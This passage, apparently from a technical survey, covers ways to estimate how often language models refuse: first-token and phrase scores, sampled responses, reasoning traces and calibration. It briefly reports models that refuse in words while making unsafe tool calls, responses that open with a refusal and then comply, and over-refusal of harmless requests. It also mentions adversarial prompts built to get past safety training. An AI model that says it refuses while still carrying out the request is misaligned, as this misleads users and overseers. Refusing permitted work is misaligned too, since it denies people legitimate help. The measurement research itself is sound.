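Hu and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the sampled refusal rate and the "Sorry" logit. This supports the shortcut less than it would if the two measures didn't both depend on how the response begins. The choice of token probably weakened the correlation. Qi and colleagues found that the same model family usually opened its refusals with "I cannot" or "I apologize", so "Sorry" would rarely come first. Hu and colleagues also used the token's logit rather than its probability.

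When Hu and colleagues split the 200 prompts at the median of each of the two measures, 86% still fell in the same half both times, compared with 50% expected by chance. This supports using even a poorly chosen token for rough screening, but it doesn't show whether a given logit corresponds to a refusal rate of 60% or 90%.

### A regression on every first token

Hu and colleagues then built a better detector, called MULI, from the first-token probabilities of the entire vocabulary. It converts the probabilities to log-odds, rescales them using the training data and combines them in a logistic regression, with a penalty that keeps most weights close to zero. They trained it on 4,698 benign and 384 toxic prompts from ToxicChat and tested it on another 4,721 benign and 362 toxic prompts.

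At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or about four benign prompts wrongly flagged, MULI detected 42.5% of the toxic prompts. Using the "Cannot" logit alone detected 8.3%, and LlamaGuard, a separate safety classifier, detected 5.3%. The test set was large enough for this comparison, though one or two benign prompts could still shift the results.

Using plain probabilities instead of log-odds reduced the AUPRC from 91.3% to 36.5%, while log-probabilities did as well as log-odds. Much of the useful information was therefore in differences between very small probabilities, such as one in a million and one in a thousand, which look almost the same without the logarithm.

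The learned weights depended on the training data. "Sorry" had one of the largest weights in a detector trained on a second collection of chats, LMSYS-Chat-1M, but a weight near zero in the one trained on ToxicChat. Hu and colleagues tested both detectors on ToxicChat, and the one trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M had an AUPRC of 79.6%, compared with 91.3% for the one trained on ToxicChat. Quantizing Llama 2 7B lowered the share of toxic prompts detected at a 0.1% false positive rate from 43.9% to 18.2%. These results suggest that a refusal estimator of this kind would also need retraining for each model version and type of prompt.

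### The "I can't" score before and after fine-tuning

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* provides a rare check of a phrase score on several versions of one model. Its researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 harmless requests with answers. They also trained two versions with some of these examples removed, one using an automatic rule and the other using human review. For each version, they averaged the probability of "I can't" over 2,500 harmful and 2,500 harmless prompts, then had a judge label responses to a random subset of 100 of each. The harmless percentages below follow from the precision and recall figures in the paper:

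| Version | Harmful: mean "I can't" | Harmful: judged refusals | Harmless: mean "I can't" | Harmless: judged refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 63.1% | 74% | 0.6% | 4% |
| All 200 examples | 98.3% | 97% | 29.7% | 38% |
| Some removed by rule | 94.2% | 96% | 25.8% | 36% |
| Some removed after review | 94.2% | 96% | 20.8% | 28% |

On harmful prompts, training on all 200 examples raised the score by 35 points but the judged refusal rate by only 23, so the score overstated the change by about half. On harmless prompts, the score rose by 29 points and the judged refusal rate by 34, so the score slightly understated the change.

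The overstatement may come largely from the small judged subset. In the larger set of 11,000 full responses, the original model refused 62.7% of the harmful requests, almost exactly the average score. If 62.7% is the right starting point, the judged rate rose by 34 points, close to the score's 35-point rise. The 74% figure has a standard error of more than four points. The judge was also given at most 30 tokens of each response, so it couldn't detect a response that began with a refusal and answered later.

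Fine-tuning could also have changed the score without changing the refusal rate. The researchers began every training refusal with "I can't provide this.", which taught the model the phrase they were measuring. For example, assume that a model refuses 80% of the time and that every response beginning with "I can't" is a refusal. If the share of refusals that begin with the phrase rises from the original 88% to 100%, the score rises from 70% to 80% while the refusal rate stays the same.

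The close match before fine-tuning also seems to depend on errors that cancel. The score was 63.1% and the refusal rate was 62.7%. If 88% of refusals to harmful prompts began with "I can't", then only about 87% of the responses that began that way were refusals. The score would then miss refusals that made up about 8% of all responses, and wrongly count other responses that made up about another 8%.

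An accurate average is also weak evidence that the score is accurate for individual prompts, which it ranked only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.764. That figure may understate how well the score works, because each prompt had only one labelled response. If the responses were random draws, a prompt with a refusal probability of 50% would get each label half the time, and no score could predict which. Sampling several responses per prompt would separate this randomness from errors in the score.

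In the table, the score looks more useful for comparing versions. On harmless prompts, it ranks all four versions in the same order as the judge does. On harmful prompts, the score for the version trained on all 200 examples differs from those for the other two fine-tuned versions by four points, while the judged rates differ by one response in 100.

### First-token choices and written answers

Multiple-choice tests provide more evidence on how well the first token predicts the rest of a response. Many evaluations record the option letter with the highest log-probability at the first position as the model's answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared that letter with the answer the model wrote in *My Answer is C*. They asked six chat models 414 survey questions about public issues, repeating each question ten times with the options in a different order each time.

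The two answers often disagreed. The mismatch rate was 66.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, mismatch rates ranged from 9.0% for Mixtral to 51.4% for the smallest Llama 2.

Refusals caused a large part of the mismatch on the survey questions. The smallest Llama 2 declined about half of them, and it also refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject. But many mismatches had nothing to do with safety, as when a model began with "Sure" or another preamble and then chose an option other than the most probable letter at the first position.

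If "I" has probability 0.90, "C" 0.06 and "A" 0.04, an evaluation that considers only the answer letters records "C", although 90% of responses would begin with "I" and might well be refusals. A first-token refusal score would include "I", so the mismatch rates that Wang and colleagues report don't measure its error. But they do show that comparing only a few listed tokens can mislead, a problem that also affects the margin between refusal and compliance tokens.

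Changing the prompt to make the first token more informative can also change the refusal rate. When Wang and colleagues told models to start with a letter, mismatches became less frequent in five of the six, but the models generally refused less often. Labelling the written answers also required a reliable method. Searching the text for an option letter gave the right label 55% of the time, while a classifier fine-tuned on about 1,000 labelled responses was 99% accurate.

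*Look at the Text* (2024) later found the same problem in Gemma 7B, which scored 50.8% on MMLU by its written answers but only 30.2% by its first tokens. A newer Mistral model scored about 53% either way. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) tries to fix the problem by supplying the start of the answer, so that the next token is more likely to be the chosen letter. This may measure knowledge better, but it would distort a measure of refusal because it skips the position where a refusal normally begins.

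The multiple-choice format can make refusals disappear even without a supplied opening. Epifantsev and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B almost always gave a letter the highest probability, even on questions it refused in most of ten open-ended samples. When it chose the correct letter on those questions, its usual refusal token had an average probability below 1%. The researchers looked only at the next token, so a response that gave a letter and then declined to continue would have counted as an answer. Still, a refusal score from the multiple-choice version of a prompt can't replace one from the open-ended version.

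### Cost and accuracy

The difference in computation grows with the number of prompts. For 10,000 prompts, a first-token score takes 10,000 passes through the model. Scoring 20 five-token phrases on every prompt adds a million tokens to process, if the software reuses its work on each prompt. Sampling 100 responses of 300 tokens to every prompt means generating 300 million tokens and judging a million responses.

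| | First-token score | Phrase score | Sampled refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model computation per prompt | One pass over the prompt | One pass over the prompt and a short pass for each phrase | $n$ full responses |
| Judgements per prompt | None after building and testing the token set | None after building and testing the list | $n$ |
| Access needed | Log-probabilities at the first position | Log-probabilities for text the caller supplies | Ordinary responses |
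| Standard error from sampling, at a true rate of 72% | None | None | 4.5 points with 100 responses, 1.5 with 900 |
| Main source of bias | Responses that don't turn out as the first token suggests | Unlisted wording, and listed openings that lead to answers | The judge's mistakes |
| Example of measured accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: 11.6% of responses began with "I", 10.1% were refusals by phrase matching | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct: 63.1% for "I can't", 62.7% judged refusals on a larger prompt set | 32 models: 28.5% by phrase list, 50% by model judge, 47% by human labels |

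## Hedged openings, delayed compliance and reasoning traces

First-token and phrase scores are accurate only if a response continues the way it began. They overestimate refusal when a response opens with a refusal or a hedge and then gives what was asked, which is called delayed compliance, and underestimate it when a response starts to help and then refuses. In reasoning models, the first token begins a chain of thought instead of the answer, so it may carry little information about refusal.

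### When the opening and the outcome differ

| Opening | Rest of the response | Effect on an opening-based score |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal, such as "I can't help with that, but..." | The requested content | Counts a refusal that isn't one |
| A warning or disclaimer | A full answer | Counts a refusal if the warning starts with a listed token or phrase |
| Help with part of the request | A refusal of the rest | Misses the refusal |
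| A refusal | A tool call that carries out the request | Counts a refusal although the system complied |

Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, collected such responses while training a classifier to detect refusals. They had GPT-4 write more examples of the types of response that an early version mislabelled. Most were compliant answers that began with a warning or a caveat. In one type, the assistant mistakes a harmless figure of speech for something dangerous, warns the user, and then answers properly. In another, it answers correctly but can sound as if it is refusing, because it explains that the question doesn't apply, for example when the user asks for a fictional character's private details.

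Rao and colleagues also include examples of requests with several tasks, one of which the assistant refuses, and they label these responses as refusals. If the assistant does the harmless tasks first, the response starts like any helpful answer, and a first-token refusal score would be close to zero.

These types come from a study of errors, so they don't show how often each occurs. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) counted hedged answers in general, giving 19 models 141 prompts about protein design, five times each at temperature 0.7. The models complied fully in 52.8% of about 13,400 responses and partially in 15.8%, meaning they addressed the task but hedged and left out substantial parts. Another 29.1% were direct refusals, 1.1% were indirect refusals, and 1.3% didn't respond to the task. The refusal rate is therefore 46% if partial answers count as refusals and 30%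 if they don't.

The in-between responses were more common on prompts about benign proteins (18.0%) than on prompts about the most dangerous ones, which the models more often refused outright (13.5% in-between). Nine of the 18 frontier models still tended to hedge and then help on the most dangerous group. Weidener and colleagues point out that this pattern is lost when responses are labeled only as refusing or complying.

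Their categories don't record whether the hedge came first. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that 32.8% of GPT-5 mini's responses opened like a refusal and 20.9% were judged to be refusals. If the judges' labels are correct, at least about 11.9% of its responses opened like a refusal without being one, and at most about 64% of the refusal openings led to a refusal.

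Refusals that come after a long lead-in seem to be rarer. Li and colleagues found that an average of 3% of refusals to openly harmful prompts had a substantive lead-in. That figure is uncertain because human annotators found only two such cases in the validation set, and a second model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, missed both. Lead-ins could be more common on borderline requests, which the study didn't cover.

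Some responses don't openly refuse but still don't provide what the user asked for. *Let Them Down Easy!* defines partial compliance as giving general information that the user can't act on, without a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry, I cannot". If the judge counts such a response as a refusal, a score based on the opening will miss it, and so will a search of the whole text for refusal phrases.

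A single label also poorly describes a response that refuses, offers a safer alternative and then includes harmful detail anyway. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives every response that isn't a clear refusal one score for whether it endorses the harmful goal and another for whether it provides usable help. A response that opens with disapproval and complies later can score low on endorsement and high on help.

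A model with access to tools can refuse in words and carry out the request anyway. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a 33.6% rate of this mismatch across seven open-weight models. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared matched runs with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 9.8% (Command-R) and 51.9% (Qwen) led to an unsafe tool call in the matched run. Because the runs were separate, this result shows that models often make unsafe tool calls for requests they refuse in chat, but not how often a single response contradicts itself. The judge therefore needs a record of the tool calls as well as the full text.

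### The refusal probability after k tokens

The chance of a refusal changes as the response unfolds. Let $r_k$ be the probability that the response ends up as a refusal, given the prompt and the first $k$ tokens:

$$r_k = P\bigl(J(x,y) = 1 \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_k\bigr)$$

Before the model generates any tokens, $r_0$ is the refusal probability $R(x)$. At the end of the response, the probability is 1 or 0, depending on the judge's label.

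Suppose the invented model from the five-token example, which has a refusal probability of 0.72, uses a tokenizer that splits "can't" into "can" and "'t". After "I", the refusal probability rises to 0.90. If the next token is "can", it falls to 0.55, because the model could still refuse or comply. One more token makes the outcome nearly certain, with a refusal probability of 0.98 after "I can't" and 0.02 after "I can help".

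These values are linked. The average of $r_{k+1}$ over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, equals $r_k$:

$$\sum_t p(t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_k)\; r_{k+1}(y_1, \dots, y_k, t) = r_k(y_1, \dots, y_k)$$

This follows from the law of total probability, because every refusal that begins with the first $k$ tokens must have some next token. If only "'t" and "help" can follow "I can", then "'t" has a probability of about 0.552, because 0.552 × 0.98 + 0.448 × 0.02 = 0.55. At the start of the response, "I" contributes 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 and the other first tokens contribute 0.09, for a total of 0.72. A sequence with this property is called a martingale.

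Reading more of the response therefore doesn't raise or lower the average estimate, but it does reduce the uncertainty. The variance of the outcome splits into two parts:

$$R(1-R) = \mathrm{Var}(r_k) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[r_k(1-r_k)\bigr]$$

The term $\mathrm{Var}(r_k)$ is the uncertainty that the first $k$ tokens resolve, and the other term is the uncertainty that remains. In the five-token example, the first token resolves 0.116 of the total 0.202, or 58%, and leaves 0.086. These figures are averages, and a single token may make the outcome less certain, as the token "can" does when it changes the probability from 0.90 to 0.55.

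The refusal probability stays the same on average as a response grows only if the model samples every token itself, with the same settings throughout. If someone else writes the opening, the average can change a lot. This property also gives a simple test of any method that predicts refusal from partial responses. If the method's average prediction over many sampled responses is 0.80 after one token and 0.70 after ten, at least one of those averages is wrong.

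### Sampling from a fixed prefix

To estimate $r_k$ for one prefix:

1. Sample a response with the deployment's template and settings, and cut it after $k$ tokens. Keep the token IDs, because converting the text back to tokens can split it differently.
2. Sample $m$ continuations from that prefix, each with a new random seed.
3. Have the judge label each complete response, including the prefix.
4. Take the share of refusals.

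Ten continuations give a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, and 100 give up to 5. Some hosted interfaces don't allow users to continue a partly written response, so this method can't be used with them. The alternative is to sample many full responses and group them by their first $k$ tokens. That works well for common openings, but rare ones get too few responses.

The number of tokens to generate rises quickly with the number of prefixes. For a 300-token response, sampling ten continuations from every position would take about 450,000 tokens, while sampling ten from only positions 1, 5, 20 and 50 would take about 11,000. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of Qwen3Guard-Stream, a safety classifier, labeled its training data. They sampled several continuations from each token prefix, estimated the risk at that point from the share that were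 unsafe, and then had a language model check the labels. Ant Group avoided this sampling by training a small add-on to score every prefix from the model's internal activations, using only one label for each full response.

The best value of $k$ depends on how much uncertainty remains after the prefix. To measure this, one can estimate $r_k$ for a sample of prefixes at several values of $k$ and average $r_k(1-r_k)$. Multiplying the average by $m/(m-1)$ corrects for using only $m$ continuations per prefix. The smallest $k$ that brings the corrected average below an acceptable level requires the least computation. Larger values leave less uncertainty but divide the responses among more prefixes, so each prefix's estimate applies to fewer responses.

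Delayed compliance makes it risky to stop at the first value of $k$ where the curve flattens. After "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", the refusal probability may not change much until the response reaches "However". The test values of $k$ should therefore extend past the first sentence.

Continuations can also improve an estimate of the overall refusal probability. With 100 ordinary responses, the five-token example has a standard error of 4.5 percentage points. If the model's first-token probabilities are known and the 100 responses are divided among those tokens in proportion, only the remaining variance of 0.086 matters, and the standard error falls to 2.9 points. Without those probabilities, sampling many continuations from a few random prefixes does worse than sampling full responses. Ten prefixes with ten continuations each would give a standard error of 11 points, because the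 choice of prefixes adds noise.

### Following the margin at every step

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, track refusal throughout a response without sampling any continuations. Their method, Temporal Logit Observability, compares tokens from 21 compliance phrases, such as "Sure" and "Step 1", with tokens from 26 refusal phrases and words, such as "I cannot" and "policy". At each step $t$, it averages the ten highest logits in each group and takes the difference:

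$$D_t = \mu_{\text{comply}}(t) - \mu_{\text{refuse}}(t)$$

A positive margin means that the compliance tokens dominate, and a negative one that the refusal tokens do.

The researchers tested this on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. They used greedy decoding to collect 720 responses to harmful requests, 60 for each of 12 combinations of model and prompt type. All the prompts were adversarial, meaning they were designed to get past safety training, so the results may not apply to plain requests. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, labelled 39.6% of the responses as harmful.

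The table gives the AUROC of several measures for separating the harmful responses from the others.

| Measure | All 720 responses | Average of the 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before the first token | 0.680 | 0.705 |
| Average margin over the first five tokens | 0.771 | 0.717 |
| First step at which refusal dominates | 0.784 | 0.679 |
| Average margin over the whole response | 0.758 | 0.750 |
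| Refusal keywords | 0.748 | 0.702 |

On all 720 responses, the first five tokens clearly add information beyond the margin before the first token. The crossing time, when refusal first dominates, does best, although its 95% interval (0.750 to 0.816) overlaps with that of the keywords (0.715 to 0.780). When results are computed separately for each combination of model and prompt type and then averaged, the crossing time falls below the keywords, and the first five tokens are hardly better than the margin before the first token. Part of the overall result therefore seems to come from differences between models and prompt types, not from telling apart responses within the same combination.

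Results also vary widely across combinations of model and prompt type. For one prompt type, the crossing time had an AUROC of 0.987 on Llama but 0.519 on Qwen, and the Llama figure is based on five harmful responses. The margin depends on a prompt's format as well as its content. A rule that stopped responses when refusal didn't dominate within five tokens raised no false alarms on plain harmless requests, but it stopped 46.0% of responses to harmless requests written in the adversarial formats.

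The margin isn't an estimate of $r_k$. Its zero point has no fixed meaning, and Park and colleagues warn that a positive value on Qwen doesn't mean the same thing as one on Llama. Greedy decoding also produces only one response per prompt, so the experiment can't show whether a given margin corresponds to a refusal probability of 30% or 70%. Estimating that probability would require sampling several continuations from prefixes with similar margins.

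The method also needs more than the 20 log-probabilities that hosted interfaces typically return. In a test on Llama, at most 3% of the tokens in either group appeared among the top 20. Margins computed from the top 20 had almost no correlation with the full margins and had the correct sign only 52% to 58% of the time. For one of the prompt types, the top 200 weren't enough either. The margin averages ten logits from each group, including those of very unlikely tokens. Short lists affect a first-token refusal score less because it adds up probabilities, which are mostly in the top few tokens.

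### Refusal in reasoning models

A reasoning model first writes a trace, a chain of thought that ends with a marker, and then gives its final answer. Its refusal probability is an average over all the traces it could write:

$$R(x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\; r(z, x)$$

Here $z$ is a complete trace, and $r(z,x)$ is the probability that the answer after it is a refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* confirms that refusal in these models depends on the text of the trace as well as on internal activations.

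Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, measured how much the reasoning trace affects compliance. They gave four open-weight reasoning models 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, and sampled five traces per prompt and five answers per trace at temperature 0.6. An automatic evaluator that did not see the trace scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

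In all four models, the scores varied much less between answers that followed the same trace than between answers to the same prompt. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation after a fixed trace was only 0.003, so the trace almost completely determined the outcome. For some prompts in each model, about half the answers complied and half refused, but all the answers after any one trace agreed.

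If the outcome never varies, this comparison can't show whether the prompt or the reasoning trace determines it. A model that always refuses a prompt might do so because of the prompt alone, or because every trace leads to refusal.

Yamaguchi and colleagues estimated a version of $r_k$ that uses sentences instead of tokens as steps, to find where in the trace the outcome becomes settled. For 32 prompts per model, they cut traces after each sentence, sampled ten continuations from each point, and scored the final answers. They chose prompts for which different traces led to different outcomes.

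In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, most of the variation disappeared within the first few sentences, and often after the first. On one prompt, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 continuations each. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on another model trained on outputs from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, the variation declined more gradually over the trace.

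The difference may come from training. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about safety policies in its trace, while DeepSeek documented no such training for the smaller model. The results of *ShallowDefend*, which trained a model to assess the request before deciding, also fit this explanation. But the models differ in many other ways, and two models are too few to separate the causes. The selected prompts are also unusual, because most prompts don't produce such different outcomes.

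### Combining sampled traces with log-probabilities

Listing all possible traces is impossible, but sampling some of them and reading the probabilities where the answer begins avoids generating the answers:

1. Sample $N$ traces with the deployment's reasoning settings, up to and including the marker that ends the trace.
2. Append any fixed text that comes before the answer, such as a newline, and read the log-probabilities at the next position.
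3. Calculate a first-token or phrase score for each trace, using a list built from answers that the model wrote after reasoning.
4. Average the scores. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{N}$.
5. For some of the traces, sample full answers as well, and have the judge check how well the scores match them.

Suppose seven of ten traces give a refusal score of 0.99 and three give 0.02. The estimated refusal probability is 0.70, with a standard error of 15 percentage points. Judging ten complete responses would be about as precise. When the trace largely determines the outcome, reading exact probabilities after it removes very little uncertainty, and only sampling more traces will reduce the rest. For the same reason, 25 answers from five traces may contain hardly more information about the refusal probability than one answer from each trace.

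The procedure still avoids generating and judging the answers. If a trace has 800 tokens and an answer has 300, the procedure generates about 27% fewer tokens. A developer could reduce this further by cutting the traces short, but only after checking, on the same model and similar prompts, that the outcome is settled by the cutoff.

The score at the start of the answer has the same weaknesses as any other score based on a response's opening. Reasoning can also change how refusals are worded. Li and colleagues found that refusals without a stated reason fell from 18% to 9% when Qwen3-32B used reasoning, but the average change across the wording features they compared in four pairs of models was only 2 percentage points.

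Some shortcuts for handling reasoning traces measure the wrong quantity. Inserting an empty trace makes the first answer token available immediately, but the result describes the model without reasoning. Using a single greedy trace gives the refusal probability after that trace, which could be close to 1 even if half of all traces lead to compliance. Discarding traces that reach the length limit biases the estimate if they would lead to refusal at a different rate from shorter traces, so they should stay in the total as unfinished responses.

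The main obstacle with commercial models is access to log-probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 models return them only with reasoning turned off, so developers who want to test the models with reasoning on have to sample and judge complete answers. Even with an open-weight model, developers must decide whether the reasoning trace is part of the response. If users can read the trace, harmful detail in it may count as compliance even when the final answer is a refusal, and a score taken at the start of the answer would not detect it.

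## Calibrating the scores of tuned models

A probability is calibrated as a prediction of an event if it matches how often the event happens. Researchers often report that tuning a model into a chat assistant harms its calibration, but most of the published evidence concerns only one event, that the model's answer is correct. A token's probability could also be a prediction of other events, so these reports may not count against estimating refusal from log-probabilities.

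### Three events a token probability might predict

Suppose a tuned model gives the first token "I" a probability of 0.90. At temperature 1 without top-p or top-k, the probability that the response begins with that token is exactly 0.90, because the software draws the token from the model's probabilities. This is true of both base and tuned models, since tuning changes the probabilities but the software still draws from them.

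0.90 may be a badly wrong estimate of the probability that the response is a refusal, because some responses that begin with "I" may be answers and some refusals may begin differently.

The event being predicted could also be that the model's answer is correct, or that a refusal is warranted. Testing calibration for either event requires an outside standard, such as an answer key or a policy on which requests to refuse. If a model refuses a harmless request 99 times out of 100, a refusal score of 0.99 accurately estimates the probability of refusal but is a very poor guide to whether the model should refuse.

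### How tuning affects confidence in answers

Two early works on the subject are *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath and colleagues (2022), and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Later papers cite them for the findings that a base model's probabilities for the answers to a multiple-choice question tend to match how often those answers are right, and that tuning weakens the match.

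Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison on six newer open-weight models. They used MMLU, the general-knowledge test, and took the probability of each answer letter as the model's confidence. They measured the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between predicted and observed frequency when predictions are grouped by probability. The average ECE was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the tuned models without their chat template, and 0.22 with it. With the template, ECE ranged from 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

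A tuned model's probabilities can have these errors and still accurately describe what it will write. If a model gives "C" a probability of 0.99 on questions where "C" is right 60% of the time, it is overconfident, but it will write "C" 99% of the time.

The effect also depends on the kind of tuning. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained three Qwen3 models to label prompts as safe or unsafe. For the largest model (8 billion parameters), supervised fine-tuning on labelled examples raised accuracy from 82% to 88% and cut the ECE from 0.17 to 0.04. Reinforcement learning, which let the model reason first and rewarded correct labels, raised accuracy to 89% but left the ECE at 0.11.

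Yaldiz and colleagues traced the overconfidence to the reasoning. Even before the reinforcement learning, the model gave its label a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.8% of sampled responses. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with a passage that had led to the opposite label on another prompt, the model switched labels in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The label token seems just to repeat the reasoning's conclusion. If refusals work the same way, most scores taken after a reasoning trace will be near 0 or 1.

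In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) found that the training method that gave the most useful confidence on mathematics problems depended on the stage of the response. On-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's feedback on its own outputs, did best before the reasoning, supervised fine-tuning during it, and reinforcement learning after it. Knowing only that a model is tuned is therefore little help in correcting its probabilities.

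### Calibration over meanings

"Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, so the probability of any one wording understates the model's confidence in that answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by sampling 50 responses to each question at temperature 1, grouping them by meaning, and taking the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions.

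Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many of the tuned models were not, and most of those were overconfident. The base and supervised fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B were better calibrated than the version also trained with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Reasoning before answering disrupted calibration on mathematics even in base models, which became underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of their responses.

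Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the loss that each kind of training minimizes. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to the training text. If a model assigned 70% probability to answers that were right only 60% of the time, moving some probability away from them would lower its loss, so training should remove the error. This works only if the model can predict, before it starts generating, how its responses will divide among the possible meanings. Training on rewards or preferences doesn't penalize the error in the same way.

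Their formula for the probability of a meaning has the same form as the refusal probability, except that a function that groups answers by meaning replaces the judge. However, their calibration test compares the result with the correct answer. For refusals, the equivalent test would check whether 70% of the prompts with a refusal probability of 70% should be refused. A model could fail this test completely even if its refusal probabilities were known exactly.

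Training a model to do better on such a test also changes how it behaves. Yaldiz and colleagues propose a loss that spreads probability more evenly over the labels when the model's choice is wrong. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a reward meant to make sampled answers agree when they are correct and disagree when they are wrong. If half the prompts of some kind should be refused and a model couldn't distinguish them from the rest, perfect calibration would mean refusing each prompt half the time at temperature 1, though a developer might well prefer the model to be consistent.

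A model's stated confidence is no substitute for a refusal score either. *Generative Evaluation of Selective Refusal in Grounded Language Models* (2025) presents a benchmark called RefusalBench, unrelated to the protein design benchmark of the same name, that tests whether models refuse when the text they receive doesn't support an answer. The models' stated confidence had an ECE of 0.23 to 0.52 on refusals and 0.41 to 0.58 on answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn of the conversation than when it appeared in the user's.

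### Scores near 0 and 1

Tuning tends to concentrate probability on fewer outcomes, a finding that likely carries over to refusal scores. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports results from giving base and tuned models the same tasks 128 times each. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the base version of Gemma 4 31B solved 87.6% of the tasks on some attempts but not others. In the tuned version, that share fell to 30.0%, while the share it always solved rose from 0% to 26.0% and the share it never solved rose from 12.4% to 44.0%. These are success rates, not refusal rates, but training that rewards refusing some requests and answering others could well have the same effect.

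A small calculation shows how quickly scores become extreme. Suppose tuning triples the log-odds of a refusal opening on every prompt. Scores of 0.20, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 then become 0.015, 0.77, 0.985 and 0.9999. (With only two possible openings, lowering the temperature to one third would do the same.)

If the true refusal probabilities change as much as the scores do, the scores stay accurate. But sharper first-token probabilities don't guarantee that a response that opens like a refusal will actually refuse, so a model may comply often even when the score is 0.9999.

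For the same reason, two models with equal scores can have different refusal rates. In the responses that Epifantsev and colleagues collected, a refusal token led to a refusal more often on Llama-3.1-8B than on Qwen3-8B. If the same rates held for a given prompt, a score of 0.50 would mean a refusal probability of about 0.44 on Llama and 0.30 on Qwen, not counting refusals that open with other tokens.

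Models also differ in how far tuning pushes their probabilities to the extremes. Oh and colleagues found the strongest effect in Gemma 4 and the weakest in Qwen3.5. Stated confidence varies similarly. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 stated confidence levels across the whole range, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite nearly always stated either about 25% or at least 80%. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore select different kinds of prompts on different models. Even two versions of one model can differ if fine-tuning teaches the newer version the phrase the score counts.

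### Testing a score against sampled rates

To find out what a score means on a particular model, a developer needs a set of prompts with both a score and a sampled refusal rate. The developer groups the prompts by score, then compares the average score with the average refusal rate in each group to produce a reliability table. *Probability calibration*, a guide from the Python library scikit-learn, describes the same comparison in graph form.

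Here is an invented example with 200 prompts and the same number of sampled responses for each:

| Prompts | Mean score | Sampled refusal rate | Score minus rate | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.88 | +0.09 | 0.045 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.040 |
| 60 | 0.02 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.021 |

The ECE weights the size of each gap by the group's share of the prompts:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\,\bigl|\bar S_g - \hat R_g\bigr| = 0.106$$

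Here $n_g$ is the number of prompts in group $g$, $N$ is the total number of prompts, $\bar S_g$ is the group's mean score and $\hat R_g$ is its sampled refusal rate. On average, a group's mean score differs from its sampled refusal rate by about 11 percentage points. Comparing only the overall averages would have hidden this, because the mean score (0.591) is close to the mean refusal rate (0.607). The score is too high where it is near 1 and too low elsewhere, so the errors almost cancel.

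The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. In this example, it would be 0.133 if all prompts within a group had the same score and the same refusal rate. Of that, 0.119 comes from the randomness of the responses and would remain even if each score equaled its group's refusal rate. The other 0.014 comes from the differences between scores and refusal rates in the table. A score can therefore have a lower Brier score because it separates prompts better, without being better calibrated, according to the scikit-learn documentation.

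Ranking measures such as AUROC don't test calibration. Squaring every score leaves the AUROC unchanged, so the AUROC reported for the "I can't" score doesn't show whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of refusal. Praharaj and Kasundra (2025), in *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, raised the AUROC of Llama Guard 3's harm categories from 0.777 to 0.906 by adding up probabilities over many possible outputs instead of using a single token. The ranking improved greatly, but the new probabilities could still be too high or too low.

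Small samples inflate the ECE, because random differences in either direction count as gaps. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, simulated perfectly calibrated predictions to measure how large the ECE could get by chance. The 95th percentile was about 0.05 for a group of 681 items and 0.20 for a group of 25. In the example, the middle group's gap of 0.20 is clearly real if each of its 40 prompts had ten responses, because the standard error is then at most 0.023. With one response per prompt, the standard error would be about 0.07.

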